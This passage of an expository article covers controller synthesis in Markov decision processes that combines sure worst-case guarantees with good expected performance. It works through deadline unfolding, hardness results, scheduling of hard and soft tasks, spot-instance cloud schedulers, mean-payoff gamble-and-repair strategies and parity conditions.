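To do this, the controller has to count its tries. If every try fails and it returns to the start with the same memory element as on an earlier visit, it will behave as it did then and may never take the exit. It needs a different memory element for each visit, so three tries need four elements and ⌊μ/4⌋ tries need ⌊μ/4⌋ + 1. As with the commuter, tossing a coin does not help. If μ is 13 and the average has to be below 4.5, only three tries will work. Memory therefore has to grow in proportion to μ.

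In this family, most of that memory barely improves the average. If μ is 1,000,001, the best strategy makes up to 250,000 tries, but a controller that stops after 29 is within a thousandth of the best average. Counting more tries helps more when tries seldom succeed. Suppose μ is 101, the exit costs 50 and a try succeeds one time in ten. With at most n tries, the expected cost is 20 + 30 × 0.9ⁿ. The full 25 tries bring it down to about 22.2, while a controller that stops after ten averages about 30.5.

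Strategies with infinite memory do no better than those with finite memory, because the unfolded graph is finite and contains every safe strategy, and its MDP has an optimal memoryless strategy. On the original graph, this strategy has to remember only the cost so far, which is below μ, and the current memory value of the nominal model, if it has one.

### Why long deadlines are hard

The unfolding has μ + 1 copies of each state, so the algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time. Bruyère and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard, starting from the Kth largest subset problem. The input is a list of positive whole numbers, a limit L and a number K, and the question is whether at least K subsets of the list have a sum of at most L. (Despite the name, the problem is about small subsets.)

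They turn such a list into a graph. The run first passes through one environment state for each number, where a fair coin decides whether that number joins the subset. All subsets are therefore equally likely, and the accumulated cost records the subset's sum. The controller then chooses between two exits. The first has a very low cost under the nominal model, but the adversary can make its cost high with a move that has probability zero under that model. The second always has the same large cost. The weights make the first exit safe exactly when the subset's sum is at most L. The best safe strategy takes the first exit after every such subset, so its average cost depends on how many there are.

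For the list 2, 3, 4 with L = 5, five of the eight subsets have a sum of at most 5: the empty one, the three single numbers, and 2 with 3. The construction multiplies each number by 4, one more than the length of the list, and adds 1 for each number left out, because weights must be positive. The scaling stops these added 1s from affecting the comparison. A subset within the limit has a total weight of at most 23, and any other has at least 24.

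The construction requires reaching the target before time 1,824. The first exit takes 2, or 1,800 if the adversary uses its extra move, and the second takes 1,787. The first exit is therefore safe after a subset that takes 23, for a total of at most 1,823, but not after one that takes 24, when the total could reach 1,824. The best safe strategy averages 690.9. The construction's expectation threshold is 699.6 for K = 5 and 474.8 for K = 6, so it correctly answers yes for five subsets and no for six.

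A fast algorithm for the combined requirement would therefore count subsets quickly. This is consistent with the pseudo-polynomial algorithm, because the deadline in the construction at least doubles with each number added to the list, and the unfolding grows just as fast.

The problem is probably harder than NP-hardness suggests. Haase and Kiefer (2015), in *The Complexity of the Kth Largest Subset Problem and Related Problems*, prove that the subset problem is PP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in the class PP if some randomised polynomial-time algorithm outputs yes with probability at least ½ exactly when the correct answer is yes. This probability can be so close to ½ that no reasonable number of runs is enough to tell whether it reaches ½.

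Haase and Kiefer show that the subset problem is this hard by using a solver for it to count the subsets with a sum of exactly B, which is known to be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. A binary search with the solver finds the number of subsets with a sum of at most B, and a second search finds the number with a sum of at most B − 1. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the number of subsets with a sum of exactly B.

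If a PP-complete problem of this kind were in NP, the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of ever larger complexity classes built on NP, would collapse to a low level, which most specialists don't expect. Because the reduction carries this hardness over to the combined requirement, there is probably no short proof that some strategy meets it. Someone could offer a strategy as proof, but checking its average may mean adding up exponentially many cases.

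The problem would still be difficult without the hard deadline. Haase and Kiefer also consider a fixed route through a network whose links have independent random delays. Determining whether the total delay stays within a limit with at least a given probability is also PP-complete, even though there are no decisions to make along the route.

The size of μ in the chosen unit is what matters in practice. A graph with 1,000 states and a one-hour deadline has about 61,000 copies if the unit is a minute and 3.6 billion if it is a millisecond. A designer can reduce the number by rounding every duration up to a coarser unit. The guarantee still holds, since no journey takes longer than its rounded time, but the rounding may exclude some safe plans.

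### Hard and soft tasks on one processor

*Safe and Optimal Scheduling for Hard and Soft Tasks* (Geeraerts, Guha and Raskin, 2018) applies the same two steps to a processor shared by hard tasks, which must never miss a deadline, and soft tasks, which incur a penalty for each miss. Jobs arrive at random intervals and need random amounts of processor time, and both become known only as they happen. The scheduler must meet every hard deadline on every run while keeping the long-run average penalty for soft tasks low. The problem is PP-hard and can be solved in exponential time.

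The cost here is a long-run average, but the worst-case requirement is only that the scheduler avoid the bad state that follows a missed hard deadline. A list of the safe moves in each state therefore describes every safe scheduler, and the second step can optimise the average cost among them.

*Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) repeats an example from that work. A hard task and a soft task each produce a job every three clock ticks, due two ticks later. The hard job takes one tick. The soft job takes one tick with probability 0.4 and two with probability 0.6, and finishing it late incurs a penalty of 10. Guaranteeing the hard job's deadline uses one of the two ticks available, so the soft job is late with probability 0.6. The average penalty is therefore 6 every three ticks, or 2 per tick. A scheduler that never runs the soft task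 is also safe, but its penalty is 10/3 per tick. If hard jobs could be late, the soft job could always have both ticks, so the guarantee accounts for the whole penalty of 2 per tick.

Real systems have more tasks, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of tasks, even when all deadlines are short. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues compared several methods. Storm, a standard tool for analysing MDPs, computes the exact optimum. Monte Carlo tree search samples possible futures a limited number of steps ahead, and deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate the value of each move. The researchers ran the last two methods both with only safe moves available and with every move available but a very high penalty for missing a hard deadline. The table gives average costs for four of their systems.

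| Tasks | States (roughly) | Storm | Tree search, safe moves only | Q-learning, safe moves only | Q-learning, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hard, 2 soft | 10⁴ | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 1 hard, 3 soft | 10⁵ | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.47 | missed a hard deadline |
| 2 hard, 5 soft | 10¹⁰ | timed out | 1.93 | 2.39 | missed a hard deadline |
| 4 hard, 12 soft | 10³⁰ | timed out | 1.2 | 2.68 | missed a hard deadline |

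Storm solved systems with up to about 10⁵ states and ran out of time at 10⁶. On larger systems, the safe versions of tree search and Q-learning still guarantee that every hard deadline is met, but they no longer guarantee the lowest cost. Q-learning with a penalty instead of the safety guarantee missed a hard deadline in six of the eight systems with hard tasks.

Finding all the safe moves can require too much computation. In that case, the scheduler can always run the hard job with the earliest deadline, and run soft jobs only when no hard job is waiting. This rule is safe whenever any safe schedule exists, and it needs no preparation. On the largest system in the table, tree search under this rule had a cost of 1.3 instead of 1.2.

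Other researchers have reduced the computation needed for the worst-case step. *Exact schedulability test for sporadic mixed-criticality real-time systems using antichains and oracles* (2024) checks whether tasks can meet their hard deadlines, and skips states that it can settle by comparing them with other states or running a quick preliminary test. On randomly generated task sets, this cut the number of states searched by up to 99.998%. The test does not include expected cost, so this reduction would help with only the worst-case part of the combined requirement.

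Uppaal Stratego, a tool for models that mix discrete choices with continuous quantities such as time, works in the same order. According to *SOS* (2019), the tool first drops the probabilities and computes a safe strategy for the resulting two-player game. This strategy can allow several choices at each point. The tool then restores the probabilities and uses reinforcement learning to find a strategy with low expected cost among those choices.

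### Cheap computers that can disappear

Recent work on deadlines and expected cost concerns rented computers. Cloud companies sell spare machines, called *spot instances*, for a third to a tenth of the normal price, but can take them back at any moment. *On-demand* machines cost the full price and stay available. A company that has to finish training an AI model by a fixed date wants to use spot instances for as much of the work as it safely can, with on-demand machines as the reliable fallback for meeting the deadline.

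*SkyNomad* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that moves such jobs between regions of the world. If an idle job has less time left before its deadline than its remaining work plus two start-up delays, the scheduler moves it to an on-demand machine and keeps it there. For example, a job with 20 hours of work, a deadline in 30 hours and a ten-minute start-up delay can wait up to 9 hours and 40 minutes for a cheap machine. This rule is another form of the test u + W(s) < μ, with some extra time for restarts.

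To optimise the average, Li and colleagues use a rule of thumb instead of solving an MDP. Their scheduler calculates the value of an hour of progress by multiplying the on-demand price by the pace the job still needs and dividing by its pace so far. Suppose the same job has done 5 hours of work in its first 10 hours. Its pace so far is ½ and it now needs ¾, so an hour of progress is worth 1.5 times the on-demand price, and even an on-demand machine is worth renting. The scheduler also predicts how long each spot instance will last and subtracts the cost of moving the job's data.

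Li and colleagues tested the scheduler by fine-tuning language models on Amazon's cloud, where it met its deadlines and cut costs by a factor of 1.25 to 3.96 compared with other systems. In simulations that replayed recorded interruptions, its cost stayed within 10% of that of a scheduler given the interruptions in advance. The guarantee assumes that on-demand machines never run out and that the job's length is known in advance, so the job can be late if either assumption fails.

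*Exploiting Spot Instances for Time-Critical Cloud Workloads Using Optimal Randomized Strategies* (Bhuyan, Kodialam and colleagues, 2026) keeps the hard deadline but drops the nominal model. An adversary decides when spot instances are available, and the scheduler is judged by the ratio of its expected cost to the cost with perfect foresight. If on-demand machines cost K times as much as spot instances, every deterministic scheduler has a worst-case ratio at least proportional to K. The paper gives a randomised scheduler that achieves √K when the deadline is not too tight, and proves that no scheduler can do better. With K = 9, the ratio is 3 as long as the deadline is at least 1.75 times the length of the job.

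In that case the scheduler rents an on-demand machine for a quarter of the job's length, starting at a random time. Outside that period, it uses spot instances when they are available. When there is no time to spare, it finishes the job on an on-demand machine. On recorded data from Amazon and Microsoft, the scheduler improved savings by up to 30% over the best earlier method. Randomness helps here because the adversary cannot tailor the supply of cheap machines to choices it cannot predict. In the problem of Bruyère and colleagues, the nominal model is fixed, so a deterministic strategy is enough to achieve the best average.

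Some deadlines in this field don't need a guarantee. *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions* (2025) gives each job a soft deadline and a later hard one. A job keeps its full value until the soft deadline, then loses value steadily until it is worth nothing at the hard one. If a job is worth $100 and its deadlines are at 10 and 15 hours, finishing at 12 hours earns $60. Even the hard deadline only limits what the job can earn, so a scheduler may do best by risking a late finish when cheap machines are likely to return.

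## Keeping a long-run average above a threshold

A small example shows why the deadline method fails for a long-run average. At a base state, a controller chooses between two options, each of which returns to base after two steps. The safe option gives a reward of 1 on each step. The gamble gives a reward of 0 on the first step, and on the second the environment gives either 9 or −1, each with probability ½. The mean payoff must be above μ = 0 on every run.

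A controller that always plays safe earns 1 per step whatever happens. One that always gambles earns (0 + ½ × 9 − ½ × 1)/2 = 2 per step on average, but an adversary can make every gamble return −1, which lowers the mean payoff to −½. Gambling forever therefore breaks the guarantee. Any finite number of gambles is still safe, because the mean payoff does not depend on any finite beginning, so there is no unsafe move for the algorithm to delete.

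Recording the total so far, as the deadline method does, doesn't help either. The total can fall arbitrarily low before recovering, so the graph would need infinitely many copies of each state. A positive total also doesn't guarantee a positive mean payoff, because a run whose total stays around 5 forever has a mean payoff of 0.

Bruyère and colleagues therefore construct a single safe strategy whose average is close to the best possible, rather than trying to describe every safe strategy. To do this, they first work out where runs can settle.

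### Where runs settle

An *end-component* of an MDP is a set of states in which every state can reach every other through moves of positive probability that stay in the set, and no move of positive probability leads out from the environment's states. The controller can therefore stay in an end-component for ever under the nominal model.

Whatever strategy the controller uses, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end-component with probability one. This is because a run that visits an environment state infinitely often will, with probability one, also take each positive-probability move from that state infinitely often, so the states those moves lead to are also in the set.

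Mean payoff does not depend on the beginning of a run, so the expected value is determined by which end-components the runs settle in and what the controller does there. The best expected value is the same from every state of an end-component, because the controller can move between any two of its states with probability one.

Without a guarantee, the controller would head for the best component it could reach, but the guarantee makes some components unusable. Bruyère and colleagues call an end-component *winning* if, from every state in it, the controller can keep the mean payoff above μ without leaving, against an adversary that picks freely among the moves of positive probability. All other end-components are *losing*. The definition uses both readings of the graph, since the nominal model determines which moves the adversary can choose from.

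Their running example has a threshold of μ = 0 and three main components, with best expected values of 4, 3 and 2. The table gives a simplified version, in which component C is the small example above.

| Component | Gamble | Safe option | Best expected value | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, then 17 or −1 | None | 4 | −½ |
| B | 0, then 13 or −1 | 1 per step | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0, then 9 or −1 | 1 per step | 2 | 1 |

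At the start, the controller can go to C or toss a fair coin. Heads takes it to a junction that leads to A and B, and tails takes it back to the start. The tosses give no reward. The controller can also move from A to B and from B to C.

Component A is losing, because its only activity is a gamble that the adversary can make the controller lose every time. The controller may spend a while there, but a finite-memory strategy that settled there with positive probability would have a run with a mean payoff of −½. That run has probability zero and makes no difference to the expectation, but the worst-case threshold applies to it all the same. The best component left is B, so the supremum of the achievable expected values is 3 instead of 4. (Strategies with infinite memory can sometimes make use of a losing component.)

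### Gambling and repairing

It is not obvious that the controller can get anywhere near 3 in B, or near 2 in C, since the strategies that reach those values are unsafe. Bruyère and colleagues get close with a *combined strategy*, which has two whole-number parameters, K and L:

1. Play a memoryless strategy with the best expected value for K steps, and record the sum of the rewards.
2. If the sum is positive, go back to step 1.
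3. Otherwise, play a memoryless strategy with the best worst case for L steps, and then go back to step 1.

In component C, take K = L = 2. Each round starts with one gamble. If the controller wins, it has 9 after two steps and starts a new round. If it loses, it has −1 after two steps, plays safe for two more, and finishes the round with 1 after four steps. If an adversary makes it lose every gamble, it therefore averages ¼ per step. Under the nominal model, the average round yields ½ × 9 + ½ × 1 = 5 and lasts ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3 steps, so the expected value is 5/3 per step.

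| Strategy in C | Worst case | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always gamble | −½ | 2 |
| Combined, K = L = 2 | ¼ | 5/3 |

Longer rounds bring the expected value closer to 2. For the values of K below, the controller needs a repair only if it loses every gamble in the round, because one win covers all the losses.

| K | L | Chance of repair | Worst case | Expected value |
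|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.667 |
| 6 | 4 | 1/8 | 1/10 | 1.923 |
| 10 | 6 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1.982 |
| 18 | 10 | 1/512 | 1/28 | 1.999 |

The requirement is only that the worst case be positive, and it always is, although it gets closer to 0 as the rounds get longer.

The same thing happens in every winning component because a repair never has to be much longer than the phase it makes up for, and the chance of needing one falls exponentially.

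**The length of a repair.** Suppose the component has n states and no reward is larger than W in absolute value. The first K steps lose at most KW. While the controller plays the worst-case strategy, every cycle the adversary can force has a positive sum, because the adversary could otherwise repeat that cycle for ever and break the guarantee. The rewards are whole numbers, so each cycle gains at least 1. Any stretch of play divides into cycles of at most n steps each, plus at most n − 1 leftover steps, which lose at most (n − 1)W. A repair of

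L = n · (W(K + n − 1) + 1)

steps contains at least W(K + n − 1) + 1 cycles, which is enough to cover both losses and leave a sum of at least 1. Every round then earns at least 1 and takes at most K + L steps, so the mean payoff of every run is at least 1/(K + L). For component C with K = 2, this formula gives L = 3 × (9 × 4 + 1) = 111, although two steps are enough. What the proof needs is only that L grows in proportion to K.

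**The chance of a repair.** Over a long phase, the average reward is very likely to be close to its expected value. Bruyère and colleagues use versions of Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains, which apply even though each reward depends on the current state. For any fixed margin, these bound the chance that K steps fall short of the best expected value by more than the margin. The bound has the form

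c₁ · e^(−c₂K),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the component and the margin. In C the gambles are independent, so the ordinary Hoeffding inequality applies. There are K/2 gambles with an average of 4 and a range of 10, and the chance that their sum is zero or less is at most

exp(−2 · (K/2) · 4²/10²) = e^(−0.16K).

If p is the chance of a repair, a round contains pL repair steps on average. The exponential fall in p outweighs the growth in L, so pL tends to zero as K grows. In C the expected value is

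2 − pL/(K + pL),

which tends to 2.

The condition in step 2 is essential. Suppose the controller followed every K steps of gambling with L safe steps, whether it had won or lost. In C the gambles can lose K/2 in total, so L would have to be more than K/2, and more than a third of all steps would be safe. The expected value would stay below ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 1 = 5/3 however large K was. Switching permanently to the safe option after a bad phase would be worse. Each phase has some chance of going badly, so with probability one the controller would eventually switch, and its expected value would be 1.

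Inside a winning component, then, the guarantee reduces expected value by only an arbitrarily small amount. Any larger loss comes from the losing components that the controller has to give up, as when it exchanges A for B in the running example.

This still holds for a higher threshold, such as a mean payoff in C above 0.9. The controller can gamble for 100 steps, then play safe for 1,402 steps if those 100 have paid 90 or less. Even if it loses all 50 gambles, the round pays 1,352 in 1,502 steps, just over 0.9 per step. The controller needs this repair in about 0.13% of rounds, and the expected value is about 1.98. If the threshold is 1, no strategy works, because the adversary can hold every strategy to a mean payoff of 1 or less.

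The guarantee covers only the average over an infinite run. After a bad phase, the controller with a threshold of 0.9 may need more than a thousand steps to bring its average back above the threshold, so someone who needs a good average every day would have to choose a different payoff.

### Moves with probability zero

The argument so far assumes that the adversary uses only moves with positive probability in the nominal model. It may also use moves with probability zero, and these can be dangerous even in a winning component. Suppose that during the safe option in B, the environment has an extra zero-probability move that has a payoff of −5 and leads back to the base state. An adversary that used it every time would keep the mean payoff below zero for as long as the controller stayed in B. B would still count as a winning component, because the definition ignores zero-probability moves.

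Bruyère and colleagues have the controller watch for these moves while it plays the combined strategy. As soon as it detects one, it switches permanently to a strategy that is safe against every move in the graph. In the example, it leaves B for C and plays safe for ever. The loss of 5 happens only once, so it doesn't affect the mean payoff, which is 1. The switch also doesn't lower the expected value, because it has probability zero under the nominal model. Switching permanently in response to ordinary bad luck would ruin the expected value.

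The controller needs a safe move from every state it might be in, and the algorithm ensures this before it analyses any component.

### The algorithm

1. If μ is the fraction a/b, replace each reward w with bw − a, and replace ν with bν − a. The worst-case threshold is now zero.
2. Find all states from which the controller can keep the mean payoff above zero against an adversary that may use every move, including those of probability zero. Delete the others. If this deletes the starting state, answer no.
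3. If the nominal model has memory, add it to the states.
4. Find the *maximal* winning components, meaning those that no larger winning component contains.
5. Set the reward of every move outside these components to zero.
6. Compute ν*, the highest expected mean payoff in the resulting MDP. Answer yes if ν* > ν, and no otherwise.

For example, with μ = ½ in component C, step 1 replaces each reward w with 2w − 1. The safe option still gives 1 per step, and the gamble now gives −1 and then 17 or −3. The gamble's expected value becomes 3 = 2 × 2 − 1, and its worst case becomes −2 = 2 × (−½) − 1. The transformation changes every average in the same way, so the answer stays the same.

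Step 2 can permanently delete states because even one visit to a deleted state would let the adversary win. The adversary could start playing against the controller from there, and rewards the controller had earned earlier would not affect the long-run average. No remaining environment state has a move to a deleted state, since the adversary could win from such a state by taking that move.

Step 4 has to find winning components inside losing ones. Suppose C also had a waiting room where the controller loses 1 per step. Each time the controller waits there, the environment lets it return to base with probability ½. A side door leads from the waiting room to another safe part of the graph. The waiting room and C together form a losing end-component, because the adversary can keep a controller that never uses the side door waiting forever, but C by itself is still winning.

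The algorithm therefore starts with the maximal end-components and solves a mean-payoff game on each, using only the moves of positive probability. If the controller wins from every state, the component is winning. If not, the algorithm removes the states from which the adversary wins and repeats the search on the rest. A graph with n states can have almost 2ⁿ end-components, but it has at most n maximal winning ones, because these never overlap. If two winning components share a state, their union is also a winning component, so they cannot both be maximal.

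After step 5, the running example yields 0 in A but can still yield 3 in B and 2 in C. Every winning component has an expected value above zero and every losing part of the graph yields zero, so a method that ignores the worst-case guarantee now makes the right choice. Step 6 therefore needs only the usual linear programme for MDPs. In the example ν* is 3, so the answer is yes for ν = 2.99 and no for ν = 3.

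An optimal strategy for the modified MDP is still not safe. In the example, the controller tosses the coin until it gets heads, but an adversary could make the coin come up tails for ever, which would give a mean payoff of 0. The final strategy therefore follows the optimal one for only a fixed number of steps. If the controller is then in a winning component, it begins the combined strategy there. Otherwise, it plays the safe strategy for ever. Suppose the controller stops tossing after ten tails in a row and plays safe in C, and in B it uses K = 18 and L = 10. The expected value in B is about 2.998, and the probability of ten tails is 1/1,024, so the overall expected value is about 2.996. If the adversary uses only moves of positive probability, the mean payoff is at least 1/28, and the switch to C covers the remaining cases.

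More tosses and longer rounds would bring the expected value closer to 3. In general there is no best finite-memory strategy, but the algorithm computes the supremum of the expected values such strategies can achieve, ν*.

The example also shows that thresholds behave differently here than in the deadline problem. If μ < −½, A is winning and the supremum is 4. If −½ ≤ μ < 1, the supremum is 3, and if μ ≥ 1, no strategy is safe. Raising μ from 0 to 0.9 therefore leaves the supremum unchanged, although the repairs have to be longer. Whenever μ and ν concern the same reward, the supremum changes at only finitely many values of μ, because the graph has finitely many components.

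### A limit on time and an average for energy

The combined strategy also shows how the server with two configurations can guarantee its time limit of 24 and still bring its average energy close to 9.3.

Suppose the server works in rounds of 1,000 tasks, with 450 in the slow configuration and 550 in the fast one. Ignoring the small overhead of switching, a round takes 450 × 45 + 550 × 5 = 23,000 units of time on average and 9,600 units of energy. If a round takes more than 24,000 units of time, the server handles the next 463 tasks in the fast configuration. This always makes up the excess, because even if every task is heavy, the round takes 31,400 units, 7,400 too many. A fast task never takes more than 8 units, at least 16 below the limit of 24 per task, so 463 of them make up at least 7,408.

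By Hoeffding's inequality, fewer than 1% of rounds need a repair. A round therefore has fewer than five extra tasks on average, and the energy stays at about 9.6 per task. The server has to leave a margin because with 475 slow tasks per round, the average time would be exactly 24 per task and about half of all rounds would need a repair. Longer rounds allow a smaller margin, and the energy then approaches 9.3 per task.

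With more than one quantity, expected values can also be misleading about single runs. Suppose the server chose a configuration at random at the start, slow with probability 0.475, and kept it for ever. Its expected time and energy would be 24 and 9.3, which are the target figures, but almost every run would average either 45 units of time or 5. Clemente and Raskin show that, inside an end-component, a finite-memory strategy can approximate any achievable combination of expected values while giving almost every run the same averages. For the server, this means alternating between the configurations for ever.

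### How fast the problem can be solved

Every step of the algorithm takes polynomial time except solving mean-payoff games in steps 2 and 4, and the number of games is also polynomial. Bruyère and colleagues therefore placed the combined problem for mean payoff in NP ∩ coNP, the same class as the games, and noted that it would be in P if the games were. They also proved that it is at least as hard as the games, so adding the expectation threshold does not change the complexity class. For deadlines, by contrast, the worst-case problem alone is in P and the combined one is NP-hard.

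Mean-payoff games are now in P, because they reduce to *simple stochastic games*, for which Kalai reported a polynomial-time algorithm in November 2026. In a simple stochastic game, a controller, an adversary and chance move a token around a graph, and the controller tries to get it to a target. Zwick and Paterson gave the reduction in the 1990s in *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs*.

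The reduction makes the game stop after each move with a very small probability. When it stops, the controller wins with a probability equal to the reward of the last move, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The controller's chance of winning is a weighted average of the rescaled rewards, with slightly more weight on early ones. If stopping is rare enough, this is very close to the rescaled mean payoff. The value of a mean-payoff game with n states and whole-number rewards is a fraction whose denominator is at most n, so a close enough approximation identifies it exactly. The stopping probability needs only a modest number of digits, which keeps the reduction polynomial.

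The new algorithm solves a family of games that includes simple stochastic games. In *Stochastic Mean Payoff Games*, Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2010) studied a version with long-run averages that also includes mean-payoff games (which they called *cyclic games*) and MDPs. They described the existence of a polynomial algorithm as a long-standing open question. Because the games are in P, the combined requirement for a single reward is also in P.

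The quasipolynomial algorithms in the *OpenAI Math Collection* had come out only weeks earlier, in a release of 722 manuscripts. According to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), the release solved 372 major open problems.

A *strongly polynomial* algorithm for linear programming also appeared in November 2026, and the two results are easy to confuse. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that linear programming was already in P, but the number of arithmetic operations in the ellipsoid method grows with the number of digits in the input. A strongly polynomial algorithm removes that dependence. The new algorithm improves step 6, which was never the obstacle.

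Linear programming does not solve the games directly. In an MDP only the controller optimises, so a linear programme can express its best choice at every state with inequalities that all bound the value from the same side. In a game, the value is a maximum at the controller's states and a minimum at the adversary's, and no single objective makes both kinds of inequality tight. Kalai lists the algorithm for games as a separate result.

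Zwick and Paterson's pseudo-polynomial method could solve games with small rewards before either algorithm appeared. It works backwards to find the best total that the controller can force in k steps, then divides that total by k. The result differs from the true value by at most 2nW/k, so about 4n³W steps are enough to identify the true value exactly. Loff and Skomra's *Smoothed Analysis of Deterministic Discounted and Mean-Payoff Games* later gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time with high probability when the rewards include enough independent random noise and the graph satisfies a condition called ergodicity. On such graphs, inputs that slow this algorithm down are rare, and a small random change to the rewards usually removes the slowdown.

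Even when the answer can be computed quickly, the controller may be large, because the memory its strategy needs can grow with the size of the rewards. Some versions of the problem also remain hard despite the new algorithm. Clemente and Raskin prove that the combined requirement is coNP-complete when the worst-case thresholds cover several rewards at once, for example if the server had hard limits on both time and energy, so a polynomial algorithm for that version would imply that P equals NP. With a worst-case limit on only one reward, they place the problem in NP ∩ coNP, however many expected values the controller also has to achieve.

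## Guarantees on every run and guarantees with probability one

Suppose a controller tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads. The chance that the first n tosses are all tails is 2⁻ⁿ, so the controller gets heads with probability one. But the run on which every toss is tails is still a path through the graph, and an adversary that picks the outcomes can produce it. Whether the controller is certain to get heads depends on which of three common meanings of "certain" is used.

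- A strategy satisfies a condition **surely** if every run in Out(σ) satisfies it. Probabilities play no part.
- A strategy satisfies a condition **almost surely** if the runs that satisfy it have probability one under the nominal model.
- The controller can satisfy a condition **limit surely** if, for every ε > 0, it has a strategy that satisfies the condition with probability at least 1 − ε. Each ε may need a different strategy, and there may be no strategy that reaches probability one.

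The worst-case threshold in the combined requirement is a sure condition, so it must hold on every run. Replacing it with an almost-sure condition seems a small relaxation, since this allows violations only on a set of runs with total probability zero.

If every move in the graph has positive probability, a plan that meets a deadline with probability one meets it on every run. This is because a run that misses the deadline has done so by some particular minute, and the finite history up to that minute has positive probability. The coin example is different because the controller fails only if the coin lands tails forever, which has probability zero, and not after any finite number of tosses.

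### Conditions that are true or false

The guarantees so far have been about numbers, but many requirements on a system are logical conditions, which each run either satisfies or breaks. The following kinds are the most common.

- **Safety:** the run never enters a given set of bad states.
- **Reachability:** the run visits a target set at least once.
- **Büchi:** the run visits a given set infinitely often.
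- **Parity:** each state has a whole number called its priority, and the highest priority that the run visits infinitely often is even.

Parity is a compact way to rank good and bad events. For example, a print server might have priority 1 while a job is waiting, 2 when the queue is empty and 3 during a crash. If the queue keeps emptying and the crashes eventually stop, the highest priority that keeps coming back is 2, which is even, so the run satisfies the condition. If the crashes stop but one job waits for ever, the highest is 1, and if the crashes never stop, it is 3. Both are odd, so the run violates the condition. Parity conditions can express every *ω-regular* requirement, a large class that includes the formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for statements such as "every request is eventually granted".

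Like mean payoff, a parity condition does not depend on any finite beginning of a run. But gambling and then repairing the total does not work for parity. With mean payoff, a controller can make up for a lost gamble by playing safe for a while, but nothing it does between crashes makes up for crashing infinitely often.

### Low cost under a hard condition

Almagor, Kupferman and Velner (2016), in *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis*, look for the lowest expected long-run cost among the strategies that satisfy a parity condition on every run. The condition might be a chip's formal specification, and the cost might be the chip's power consumption or the number of input sensors it has to read.

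One example works like a machine that must pass a self-test infinitely often. Normal running costs 1 per step. The controller can try a quick test, which passes with probability ½ and costs 10 if it passes. The controller can also switch permanently to a mode that satisfies this requirement by itself but costs 10 per step.

The controller can get close to a cost of 1 by working in rounds. In round i it allows itself k + i quick tests, where k is a number chosen in advance, and it switches to the expensive mode only if they all fail. After each pass it runs normally for a while, longer each time, so that the cost of testing vanishes from the long-run average. Every run either passes infinitely many tests or ends in the expensive mode, so the condition holds surely. The chance of ever switching is less than

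2^(−(k+1)) + 2^(−(k+2)) + … = 2⁻ᵏ,

so the expected cost is below 1 + 9 × 2⁻ᵏ. With k = 10, that is about 1.009. (A controller with finite memory cannot get below 10.)

No strategy brings the cost down to exactly 1. If the controller never switches on any run, an adversary can violate the condition by making every test fail. If it switches on some run, it does so after a finite history, which has positive probability, and every step from then on has a cost of 10.

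Almagor and colleagues placed this problem in NP ∩ coNP. Their algorithms run in polynomial time, apart from the step of solving *parity games*, in which an adversary tries to break a parity condition. Parity games reduce to mean-payoff games, so the polynomial-time algorithm of November 2026 also solves them, which puts the problem in P. For hard conditions written in LTL, the problem takes doubly exponential time, but so does finding a controller that satisfies the formula regardless of its average performance.

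### One condition surely, another almost surely

*Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) replaces the cost with a second parity condition. The first condition must hold on every run and the second with probability one.

Their opening example gives the same machine a different fallback. Instead of the expensive mode, the controller has a full test, which always passes but requires the machine to shut down and then start up again. The first condition is that the machine passes infinitely many tests of either kind. The second is that it shuts down only finitely often.

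No strategy satisfies both surely. If an adversary makes every quick test fail, the controller must either shut down infinitely often or stop passing tests. To satisfy the second condition almost surely, the controller can allow itself i quick tests in round i and shut down only if they all fail. Every round then ends with a pass, whatever the adversary does. Round i ends in a shutdown with probability 2⁻ⁱ, so the expected number of shutdowns over the whole infinite run is

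½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

A random variable with a finite average is finite with probability one, so the second condition holds with probability one. The limit on quick tests has to keep growing, because with any fixed limit, shutdowns would keep happening for ever with probability one.

Berthon and colleagues generalise this to end-components that they call *ultra-good*. The controller needs two strategies that stay inside such a component:

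- a **fallback strategy**, which satisfies the first condition surely and, with probability one, reaches a state whose priority for that condition is even and higher than every odd priority in the component;
- a **main strategy**, which satisfies both conditions almost surely.

In the example, the full test is the fallback strategy and the quick test is the main strategy. We can choose the main strategy so that it eventually stays in one part of the component, where the highest priority for each condition is even. The *top states* are the states in that part with the highest first-condition priority. The controller combines the two strategies as follows, starting with i = 1.

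1. Follow the main strategy for nᵢ steps, with nᵢ large enough that the run visits a top state with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁱ.
2. If it did, start round i + 1.
3. If it did not, follow the fallback strategy until it reaches its high even priority, and then start round i + 1.

The first condition holds on every run because it holds in each of the three possible cases. If the run completes step 3 infinitely often, it keeps visiting an even priority that outranks every odd one in the component. If the run never leaves step 3 after some point, the fallback strategy alone satisfies the condition. If step 3 is no longer necessary after some point, every later round visits a top state, and the run stays in the part where those states outrank every odd priority.

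For the second condition, the probabilities of needing the fallback add up to a finite number, so with probability one the controller needs the fallback only finitely many times. After the last time, the controller follows the main strategy forever.

Outside these components, the controller only has to reach one of them with probability one while still satisfying the first condition on every run. Berthon and colleagues prove that this is necessary and sufficient, and that the problem is in NP ∩ coNP.

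### When the fallback is permanent

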